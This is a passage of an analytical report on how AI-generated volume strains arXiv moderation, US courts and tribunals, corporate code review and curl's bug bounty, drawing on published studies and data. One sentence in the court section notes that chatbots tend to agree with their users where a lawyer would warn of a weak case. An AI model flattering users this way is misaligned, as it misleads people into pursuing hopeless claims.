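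Automatic checks can greatly exaggerate the number of invented citations, as İlter (2026) shows in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* using his own mistake. In January 2026 he reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models matched no existing work. His software had extracted the references from PDF files and often joined an identifier to the text after it, which made real references appear not to exist. It also found no references in 16 of the papers. In November İlter published a new audit, based on the authors' source files, that found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the citations he had originally counted as phantoms.

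The new audit still needed a person to read the doubtful entries. Its first automatic pass flagged 49 references as possibly invented, but 44 of them were legitimate, and it missed eight of the 13 that were invented. Most of the invented references combined the subject of a real work with false authors and a changed title, and two carried the real work's correct identifier.

The 13 references came from only four papers, and 11 of them from two. If they had been scattered at random, about 23% of the papers would have contained at least one, but only 8% did. This suggests that a few careless authors cause much of the problem. If so, penalties could be effective without reaching many people. An invented reference shows that the author did not check the source and that no reviewer noticed, though the paper's results may still be correct.

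### New rules and their results

arXiv does not carry out peer review, but volunteer moderators check that papers meet basic scholarly standards. It has tightened its rules four times in a year. In October 2025, its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. The Decoder reported that arXiv did not regard this as a new rule, because it had never officially accepted such papers and moderators had only let them in at their discretion. The change saves moderators work partly by leaving the judgement to journals and conferences, which are short of reviewers themselves.

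In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough (Gault, 2026). In May it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contained incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. İlter's results support both views, since the worst offenders may be few but finding them takes careful reading.

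Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Gault quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks.

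According to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, rejected papers count towards the monthly limit of two, and a 2024 limit of three papers under consideration at once still applies. But papers that a co-author submits do not count towards the monthly limit, so ten people who always write together could still submit 20 papers a month. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns.

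arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. The limit had no obvious effect on the total, but one month is very little evidence, and submissions might have risen faster without it. The total is also a poor measure of success. If the limit stopped a few people from sending dozens of weak papers each, moderators could have more time for everyone else even while the number of submitters grew. Better measures would be moderation delays and the number of papers per submitter, before and after October.

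Desk rejection has a clearer result at *Organization Science*, where papers with AI scores above 70% made up 10% of submissions after ChatGPT's release but 6% of those that editors sent to reviewers. This screening spares reviewers some of these papers but gives deputy editors more to read.

Some conferences, like MoltJournal, require authors who submit papers to review other people's. A study comparing reviews from before and after this rule would have to measure their quality as well as their number, because an unwilling reviewer can now produce a plausible report in minutes.

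The case for submission fees depends more on models than on results from journals, but patents provide a before-and-after example. Naito cites research on the European Patent Office, which in 2008 introduced fees for applications with too many claims, the numbered statements of what an invention covers. The number of claims fell, but applicants kept the same breadth of protection by writing the claims differently. Authors might respond to a fee per paper by putting more into each one. That could be an improvement where they had been splitting one study into several thin papers, which arXiv says has become more common, but each paper would take longer to review.

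### Correction after publication

Peer review does not have to catch everything if science also corrects itself after publication. Researchers build on useful papers, try to reproduce the results they depend on, and ignore much of the rest. This is an important advantage as volume grows, because editors have to decide on every submission, but researchers do not need to replicate papers that nobody uses, even if AI adds 10,000 of them.

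AI may help readers find useful papers. Kusumegi and colleagues studied visits to arXiv after the search engine Bing added an AI chat service in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, those from Bing began to open more books, newer papers and papers with fewer citations. Authors who adopted AI also cited newer work. These changes might bring attention to good but overlooked research, but they do not show that readers were checking it.

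Citation is a weak check because people can cite a paper without reading it, or even cite one that does not exist. İlter points out that errors in survey papers can spread particularly far because later authors reuse their reference lists. If enough authors copy a false reference, its citation count will make it look well established.

İlter's correction of his own paper shows how the process can work. Prompted by a reader who asked how the 17% fitted with the paper's breakdown of the failures, İlter re-examined the data and published a new version ten months after the first. This required an attentive reader, surviving data and an author willing to admit a large mistake. In ten months, other people can also repeat the wrong figure, and an author can get a job or a grant because of a paper that later proves unsound.

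Whether replication can keep up depends on how many of the new papers people rely on. Suppose researchers can replicate 1,000 studies a year, and people rely on 1,000 of the studies published each year. If AI doubles the number of papers but people still rely on only 1,000, replication can cover all of those, provided that people can identify them. If people rely on 2,000, half of those will go unchecked. AI could increase capacity where replication means rerunning code, as Maier's agents did, but it would help much less where somebody has to recruit patients or grow crops.

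Correction can also come too late when people act on a paper immediately. Naito gives an example from 2020, before ChatGPT. A paper based on data that nobody could verify led the World Health Organization to pause hydroxychloroquine testing in a major trial. The journal retracted the paper only after the pause.

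## Records from courts and tribunals

A court has to act on every lawsuit filed, whereas scientists can ignore a useless paper. It cannot stop accepting cases for a few weeks, as Clarkesworld did with story submissions, and only Congress can add judges to the US federal courts. Court records are therefore a good place to see what happens when claims become much easier to write while the number of people deciding them hardly changes.

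### More people suing without a lawyer

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed in federal courts since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of these cases involved a party without a lawyer. The share had risen to 16.8% by the year to September 2025.

| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases | Sampled complaints with AI text |
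|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | About 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022 only) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

The case counts cover years ending in September, and the complaint samples cover calendar years. The number of cases with lawyers changed little, which suggests that many of the new litigants would not otherwise have sued. Some people may also have dropped their lawyers while other represented cases took their place.

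Almost all the growth came from people bringing cases. Self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year before AI to 39,167 in 2025, while self-represented defendants fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Shah and Levy also found that the self-represented share rose sharply in types of case where people often represented themselves before AI, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. It barely moved in fields such as patents and product liability, where writing the first document is a small part of the work.

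A method of suing can spread quickly. In Vermont, self-represented people used to file about 45 cases a year, but in 2024 they filed 1,121. Nearly all the additional cases asked a judge to order the immigration agency to decide a delayed application. Online groups had shared instructions for suing in Vermont because the court there was small and fast. One Reddit user, who had drafted the request with Microsoft's Copilot, posted a guide that suggested paying a freelance lawyer $150 to polish it. The applicants had real grievances. Leaving Vermont out lowers the national share by less than half a percentage point.

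### How much of the text comes from AI

Shah and Levy checked for AI writing in complaints, the documents that start lawsuits. They ran 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, the detector that *Organization Science* also used. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 36 of the 200 (18%) from early 2026. Given the sample size, the true flagging rate for early 2026 could be anywhere between about 13% and 24%.

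The best-known criticism of the study, Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, calls detectors suspect. It cites false alarms for non-native English writers and research in which detectors missed most AI text after someone had paraphrased it. False alarms cannot easily explain the rise, because Pangram flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT, when non-native speakers were also suing. Missed AI text would mean that 18% is too low. The critique also describes the 1,600 complaints as the work of self-represented people, but the sample includes lawyers' complaints, and probably too many of them, because it came from an archive to which mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute.

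*Detection Objection*, a Stanford paper on complaints in four state courts, gives a stronger reason for caution. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. Legal writing repeats stock phrases and uses a narrow vocabulary, which gives detectors less evidence to work with, and the companies that build detectors may not have trained them on it.

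The researchers therefore needed filings that they knew came from AI. They used nearly 1,000 in which judges had found invented citations, and compared them with filings from before ChatGPT's release. Their method estimates how many new complaints resemble the AI filings more than the older ones.

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose a strict setting flags 10% of the old complaints, 80% of the known AI filings and 35% of this year's complaints. If this year's complaints are a mixture of the two kinds, the same correction as for AI-written reviews gives an AI share of (35 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 36%. A looser setting might flag 40% of the old complaints, 98% of the AI filings and 61% of this year's. The share of this year's complaints flagged is much higher, but the estimated AI share is (61 − 40)/(98 − 40), or 36% again.

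The calibrated estimate of the share of Santa Clara complaints drafted with AI rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco and says the figures exclude debt collection cases. The estimate could be too low, because people who file invented citations are careless, and careful users may leave fewer traces. It could also be too high if people now write more like AI.

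*Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), from the local news site Focal News, gives separate figures for Santa Clara. Signs of AI appeared in 19% of complaints filed by self-represented people in 2024 and 72% in 2026, and in about a third of those filed by lawyers. If the overall share is around 40%, then fewer than one complaint in five came from a self-represented person, and lawyers filed about two-thirds of the AI-assisted complaints.

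### Other explanations for the rise

AI text in complaints does not show that AI caused the additional lawsuits, since the same people might have sued anyway and written the complaint themselves. Shah and Levy say they do not identify a causal effect. Everyone gained access to the models at the same time, so there is no group without AI for comparison. But Shah and Levy call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion, and Georgetown Law is right that this goes further than the data.

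The critique proposes that household debt brought more people to court, since people who cannot pay a credit card bill get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more borrowers were falling behind. In federal courts, however, self-representation grew among plaintiffs, while the number of self-represented defendants fell. This doesn't rule out debt as a cause, because lenders mostly sue in state courts and a struggling borrower may also sue a lender. The critique reasonably adds that self-representation grew in the types of case that affect poorer people, a pattern both explanations predict.

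Fee waivers provide a better test of whether hardship explains the growth in self-represented filings. In *The New Pro Se* (2026), the legal scholar Cohen-Sasson analysed about 2.8 million federal cases. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who received a filing-fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. Together with his case counts, these rates imply that filings with a waiver rose by about 31% and filings without one by about 72%. Hardship may have contributed to the growth, but about three-quarters of the additional cases came from people who did not get a waiver.

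Georgetown Law's second explanation is that the federal government stopped suing on people's behalf. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or reversed 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new lawsuits and lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers. The timing fits only part of the rise. Self-represented filings in 2025 were 18,280 above their earlier average. Of these, 10,012 were added in the last year, most of which came after the change of government in January, but the other 8,268 came too early for this explanation. Even if the explanation is right, AI may have helped people bring cases that an agency would once have brought for them.

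The critique's third point is that filings were already rising in 2021. One of Shah and Levy's two data sources shows the self-represented share growing from 12.5% in 2021 to 14.1% in 2022, before ChatGPT. But that rise only returned the share to its 2019 level, and it reached 19.9% by 2025. This source gives higher shares throughout than the one in the table. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by 3 points a year afterwards.

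Self-represented filings also rose during and after the financial crisis, by 42% between 2008 and 2012 according to Georgetown Law. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites court statistics that show a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Even the larger figure is well below the recent increase, which took filings to 79% above their long-run average.

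Self-represented plaintiffs filed 55% more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before, but the amount of visible AI writing in their complaints is a reason not to attribute all of the growth to AI. Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 of their complaints, in civil rights and a group of other statutory cases, for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI favours. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the share with strong signs of AI rose by 13.9 percentage points. By comparison, the additional cases made up a little over a third of the later total. Even if AI made possible all the lawsuits behind the rise in complaints with strong signs of AI, those lawsuits would account for less than half the growth. The rest must come from AI help that leaves little trace, such as advice about whether to sue, or from other causes.

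AI probably explains a substantial part of the rise, because debt and weaker enforcement alone do not fit its timing and make-up very well. Nobody yet knows how large that part is. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has been able to show whether AI is driving lawsuits that would not otherwise have come to court.

### What happened to the cases

Courts have so far kept pace with the rise in self-represented cases by one measure. About the same share of these cases ended within 180 days of filing as before the pandemic. Because far more were filed, the number that ended this quickly roughly doubled, from 2,000 to over 4,000 a quarter.

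However, more happens inside each case. Every filing, order and scheduled hearing adds an entry to a case's docket, the court's official list of events. Self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries in their first 180 days before AI and 23.3 by spring 2025, a rise of 38%. Total entries per court in this 180-day window rose by 158%, with the rest of the increase coming from the growing number of cases.

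Lawyers also contributed, since early entries in represented cases rose from 18.2 to 22.5 per case and there are many more of these cases. If a group of courts used to receive 700 cases with lawyers and 100 without, and the number with lawyers stayed the same, the represented cases would now produce about 3,000 more entries, compared with about 2,700 more from the self-represented cases. This supports Georgetown Law's complaint that the study attributes too much of the burden to people without lawyers. Entries are only a rough measure of work, though, because a judge may spend a minute on one and a week on another.

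The results of cases changed little:

| Result of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | About 60% | 63% |
| Settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

If easier drafting had mostly attracted hopeless claims, dismissals should have risen more. But the table excludes cases that took longer than six months, including most of the seriously contested ones, so it is weak evidence about the quality of claims overall.

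Cohen-Sasson compared complaints filed after ChatGPT's release with and without signs of AI. Judges dismissed 61.1% of those with signs of AI and 53.6% of those without. Of the AI-flagged cases, 47.8% ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39% of the others. The flagged complaints had more legal citations per page but did not win more often. Only 47 of the flagged cases had a clear judgment for one side, and plaintiffs won about three of them, so these data cannot show whether AI raises or lowers the chance of winning.

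The difference in dismissals may partly reflect timing. AI use grew every year, so flagged complaints tend to be more recent, and recent cases appear in the data only if they ended quickly, often by dismissal. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many cases are still pending, while Shah and Levy reduce the problem by giving every case the same 180 days. The two studies are compatible, because if about 14% of complaints come from AI and judges dismiss these 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

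AI-written complaints might do worse for several reasons. Federal courts require specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a model can supply citations more easily than facts about the litigant's life. Drafting a complaint used to take enough effort to discourage some people with weak cases, as in the screening models. A lawyer might have warned the others that their cases were weak, whereas chatbots tend to agree with their users.

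Plaintiffs who had not appeared in the data before filed 79.4% of the flagged complaints and 70.2% of the others. Some of them may have sued elsewhere, but the difference suggests that AI is bringing new people to court as well as helping habitual litigants.

AI has helped some people who don't have a lawyer. Nan Zhong, a software manager, wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but found none to take the cases. He and his son used AI to write their complaints, and have partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. By contrast, a defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed her case. He thought a lawyer could have won her something.

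Georgetown Law argues that improving outcomes would make it harder to call these litigants a burden. Its critique counts the fall in losses and the rise in settlements but leaves out the rise in dismissals. If dismissals count as defeats, the failure rate among quickly resolved cases fell only from 79% to 76%. But the number of self-represented cases settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. The data do not record what these litigants received, and a company may pay a small amount to end a case it expects to win. Still, more people can get justice even when most cases fail, if enough people with good claims used to stay out of court.

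In *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Judge Braswell accepts that AI-assisted filings may add to judges' workloads, but she and many other judges find the cases easier to rule on. A clear 20-page complaint can take less time than a confused five-page one. None of these studies measured judges' hours per case, so steady waiting times might mean that filings are easier to read, that judges are working harder or that they are taking less care.

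### Two employment tribunals

The change should affect employment tribunals more than federal courts, since these tribunals exist partly so that workers can bring a claim without a lawyer. The workload of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles dismissals and other workplace disputes, has grown by more than 70% in three years. With the same staff and hours, the time available for each case would fall by about 41%.

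The commission has responded by using online forms and holding shorter conferences, the meetings at which it tries to get the two sides to settle. A form that asks for the date of dismissal and the employer's stated reason prevents a worker from submitting 40 pages of AI-written argument instead. Shorter conferences let the same staff see more people, but fewer disputes may settle, or workers may accept less because nobody had time to understand the case. The commission could check this by comparing settlement rates and amounts from before and after the change.

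Since 20 October 2026, people using the commission have also had to disclose their use of AI. These disclosures could eventually give a better count of AI use than any detector, if people answer honestly, including those with the most to hide. A disclosure does not show whether a claim is sound, because a worker with an excellent case may need help with writing.

Claims to British employment tribunals rose more sharply, by 39% in a year. The backlog grew by 55%, or about 23,000 claims, to 64,000. If the tribunals finish as many claims a month as before, a person who joins the end of the queue will wait 55% longer. Queueing theory predicts that a backlog will grow faster than arrivals when an institution has little spare capacity.

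One set of figures covers only new claims and the other also covers unresolved ones, so comparing them doesn't show that the Australians are coping better. The totals also don't show how much of either rise comes from AI, since more redundancies or a new employment right would also bring in claims. The number of claims per thousand dismissals would be more useful, because it should rise if AI makes people more willing to claim and stay flat if employers are just dismissing more people.

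### Fees, bans and limits on what judges will read

Federal courts charge $405 to start a civil case, about twice the median fee in state courts. AI has made complaints easier to write, and the number of people who paid the federal fee rose sharply even though AI did not lower it. A higher fee would discourage more of them, though not necessarily those with the weakest claims.

From 2013, Britain's employment tribunals charged up to £1,200 for a claim that went to a hearing. Claims fell by about two-thirds and stayed low. The share of claims that succeeded did not rise, so the fees had not mainly deterred weak claims. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful because they prevented access to justice.

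Judges can also order someone who repeatedly files baseless cases to get permission before filing another. This restriction is harder to escape than a ban from Clarkesworld, because a litigant usually has to sue under their legal name. It works well against a person who files dozens of lawsuits, but Cohen-Sasson's figures on first-time plaintiffs suggest that much of the AI-assisted growth comes from many people who each file one, and the restriction does little about them.

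A third option is for courts to refuse material that does not help decide the case. When Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota dismissed one self-represented suit, he wrote that a litigant cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to search them. This returns the work of selection to the litigant, who can do it with the least effort now that a model can shorten a document as easily as lengthen it. Page limits do the same without anybody having to read the excess first. But a person without legal training may cut the one fact that mattered, and the woman with the long complaints may have lost a good claim partly because of how she presented it.

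### Have penalties slowed invented citations?

Invented citations are the AI errors that courts can punish most easily. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The decision became famous and gave lawyers across the country a reason to take notice.

Penalties have since grown. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a lawyer in Oregon was ordered to pay $109,700, possibly a record. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Not every judge wants to be harsh. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports a penalty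 one cent below the $1,000 threshold at which California law requires notice to the state bar, which licenses lawyers.

The number of known cases has kept rising. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It had more than 1,200 entries in early April 2026, and OPB reported that they were still arriving at an increasing rate. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 2,000 by mid-November. The database therefore gained about 800 decisions in seven and a half months, while the first 1,200 took almost three years. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) separately reports over 1,000 filings with invented citations, and growth from year to year.

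These counts show that penalties have not stopped the problem, but they don't show that penalties have no effect, because AI use has also grown. If AI-assisted filings rise fivefold and those with invented citations rise threefold, users have become more careful even though the total is higher. Opponents and judges have also learned to look for invented cases, so they probably catch a larger share. The database also records decisions, which may come months after the filing.

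Deterrence probably works better on lawyers, because they have a licence and a reputation to lose and they hear about other lawyers' penalties. Hicks notes that most of the decisions in the database involve self-represented people, many of whom are probably in court for the first time. Someone who does not know that a chatbot can invent cases will not be deterred by the penalty for citing one. Fines also seem uncommon for this group. The business site TechRound counted at least 24 self-represented litigants fined since mid-2023. That count may cover only the United States, but it is tiny compared with the number of decisions.

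A warning would be more useful to these people before they file. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a 2026 rule under which lawyers and self-represented people must independently verify any citations and evidence that AI produces. Those who don't may lose the case. Other places leave the matter to local judges. In North Carolina, only one trial court district had issued an order on AI when Denning reviewed the rules in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*. Researchers could use this variation to compare invented citations per thousand filings in courts that adopted a duty to verify early with those in similar courts that did not.

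Courts could also check every citation automatically, if software were reliable enough. Liu and colleagues tested this by inserting errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. A GPT-5 agent that could search for sources found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. It also took an average of 15 steps per excerpt.

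Newer models may do better, but part of the difficulty was that many court decisions are available only in commercial databases. Free checking tools and self-represented people therefore cannot always confirm that a case exists. Public access to decisions would help both, but subtler errors would remain, such as citing a real case for a point it does not support. Dan Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, worries about arguments that contain no invented cases but are still unreliable.

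### Deciding a case and guiding other people

Courts provide a private service by settling disputes between parties, and a public service by issuing rulings that guide and deter other people. A large volume of AI-generated material can harm either service without visibly harming the other.

The private service was imperfect even in routine cases. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor by default, usually because the debtor never replied. When no opponent appears, only the court can catch mistakes in these cases. The audit found that 4% had serious defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment.

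Companies can use AI to file these claims in bulk, which Georgetown Law considers a greater threat than people suing without lawyers. Law360 Pulse's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil cases in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Court administrators do not know whether AI contributed, and a rise this large in ChatGPT's first full year probably had other causes. But if debt cases multiply, a court that checks each one as poorly as before will wrongly order more people to pay, even though its waiting times may look normal.

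AI may help with this part of the work. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review default judgments with and without an AI assistant that pointed to the relevant passages. For legal requirements that involved searching many documents, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The students had more time and resources than court staff, so the gains in a real court could differ. Because a person still makes the decision, this use of AI avoids some of the difficulties with AI judges.

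The courts' public service depends on judges having time to hear full arguments and explain their decisions. Nearly half of the AI-flagged cases in Cohen-Sasson's data ended before the defendant answered, and such cases seldom settle a new question of law. If they take up more of judges' time, the cases that could guide other people may get less attention. Courts cannot easily compensate by deciding more cases, since federal judges may not currently use AI to draft opinions.

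The UK Supreme Court relied partly on this public value when it struck down the tribunal fees. Employers have a reason to respect workers' rights if they know workers could enforce them, even when nobody sues. Making claims easier to bring could therefore improve the conduct of employers who never appear in court. The effect would weaken if employers expected a claim from every dismissed worker, however well the employer had behaved, because good conduct would then save them less trouble.

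The Vermont cases could serve the two purposes very differently. An applicant who sues may benefit by getting a decision sooner. But if the immigration agency responds only by moving people who sue to the front of its queue, everyone else waits longer, and each success gives the next applicant a reason to sue. A ruling that set a general limit on delay would also help applicants who never go to court, if the agency had enough staff to comply.

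## Records from firms and software projects

Managers can usually respond to overload faster than judges or editors. Software companies also record in detail who checked which piece of work, so code review is the best place to see what managers do when AI speeds up production.

### From a proposed change to a release

Programmers usually edit a separate copy of a product instead of the working version. A developer saves related edits in bundles called commits, then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to accept the change. Automatic tests run, and a reviewer may read the code and ask for corrections. Someone then merges the change into the main version, which developers package from time to time as a release for users. If a merged change causes trouble, developers can revert it, which means undoing it with another change.

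*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. They reached the target apparently without splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

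AI's share of this increase is uncertain. He and colleagues compare developers who used AI with coworkers who did not use it in the same month, and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at the same time, in early 2026, and the data cannot show how much of it came from AI, for example through better models.

The number of people reviewing code grew more slowly than the code:

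| Measure | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the whole company | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The counts behind these percentages are more alarming. For every 1,000 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled 3,100. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 110 to about 990. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 390 to about 650, so reviewers were not doing less in total. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without comment, but it seems unlikely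 that they read twice as much code just as carefully without finding more to comment on.

Reviews also took longer. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written spent about 20% longer between the first human review and the merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth used to take more than 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Company-wide delays fell after their peak, but mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review. A manager who watched only the average delay, or only the company's chosen target, the number of merged pull requests, would have missed the change in how people checked the code.

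### What a reversal rate can miss

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and developers' changes were no more likely to be reverts after they adopted AI. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is often easier to fix a bad change with a further change than to revert it, and the fix then counts as extra output. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, and new features 2.1 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones that AI had introduced. They found that in the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

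The evidence has a bigger gap on faults that take time to appear. The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026. If a security hole takes a year to discover, or code becomes steadily harder to modify, almost none of the harm from the newest code would appear in the record. The reversal rate could also stay low because people read less of the code and miss its faults.

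Industry data summarized by hyrax.dev (2026), a vendor's site, are much less reassuring. Across 22,000 developers, incidents per pull request more than tripled, and merges without any review rose by 31%. The data come from another vendor, so they deserve less weight than a study with a comparison group and published methods, but they include incidents, which a count of reverts leaves out.

### More code than releases, and more apps than users

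Most of the extra code that developers write with AI tools may never reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved code changes) by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50% and releases by 30%.

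A bottleneck would produce this pattern. Suppose coding accounts for a quarter of the work behind a release, and people do the rest at their old speed. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only a third. The model that Demirer and colleagues fit to their data applies this idea at every step from lines of code to releases. In a simplified version with human effort held fixed, if the output of one step is A times its old level, the output of the next is

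(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times its old level. However large A becomes, the next step can grow by at most 59%. After five such steps, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by about 9%. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised them by 10%. Agents that work alongside a developer raised them by 20%, presumably because they also help with later steps. The bottleneck can therefore move, and it may loosen if AI becomes better at testing and review.

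The model assumes that people limit the later steps, so its good fit does not prove that they do. AI code may instead be wordier, or developers may add code that doesn't justify a new release. At the company He and colleagues studied, by contrast, the bottleneck is visible in the longer reviews.

Weak demand better explains what happened after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. New Android apps and Chrome browser extensions also increased without a rise in total downloads. If users have limited time for new apps, the totals would stay flat even if the additional apps were as good as the old ones. The totals would also stay flat if developers of the additional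 apps had skipped the testing and polish that attract users. Demirer and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A manager who hires reviewers should get more releases where review is the bottleneck, but this will not create customers for products that people do not want. The same company could face both limits at different steps.

### What happened when curl stopped paying for bugs

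Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes and bug reports from strangers, whom they cannot dismiss or reassign. The best-documented case is curl, a tool for transferring data that has billions of installations. From April 2019 it paid bounties for reports of security flaws. *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* (Chiang, 2026) reports that curl confirmed 87 flaws and paid over $100,000 for them, or about $1,150 each. More than 15% of reports were valid in the early years, but fewer than 5% were from 2025, when AI-written junk surged. At a 5% success rate, a report still earned about $57 on average, which is attractive pay for a few minutes with a chatbot, though poor pay for a day's research.

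The curl project first tried less drastic remedies. LWN, a news site covering Linux and open source, reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

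Reports fell at first, but by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Nearly all showed signs of AI use, but the junk had largely gone, and the confirmed share was back at 15–16%. At these rates, a period that previously brought 100 reports with five real flaws would now bring 200 reports with about 30.

Developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, so better AI models probably explain much of the improvement. Ending the bounty may also have contributed, since removing a reward should discourage weak submissions, much as a fee would. But curl changed its reporting platform twice in these months, which makes that effect harder to isolate.

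Better reports did not reduce the workload. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for a talk in October, that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that good reports take longer. A developer may be able to dismiss a false report on finding that the function it mentions does not exist, but confirming a true one requires working out whether an odd behaviour could ever harm anyone. Curl cannot ignore AI-assisted reports, because that would leave real flaws in its users' software, as Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop*.

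So the project's maintainers accepted no reports of security flaws in July. They feared a surge of reports when they reopened, but Stenberg wrote on 8 August 2026 that seven had arrived in the first week, one of them a confirmed flaw. The pause apparently did more than postpone a month's work, though some flaws that people would have reported in July may have stayed unfixed for longer. The relief was temporary, however. In October about ten reports a day arrived for several days, and Stenberg described the main developers as overloaded.

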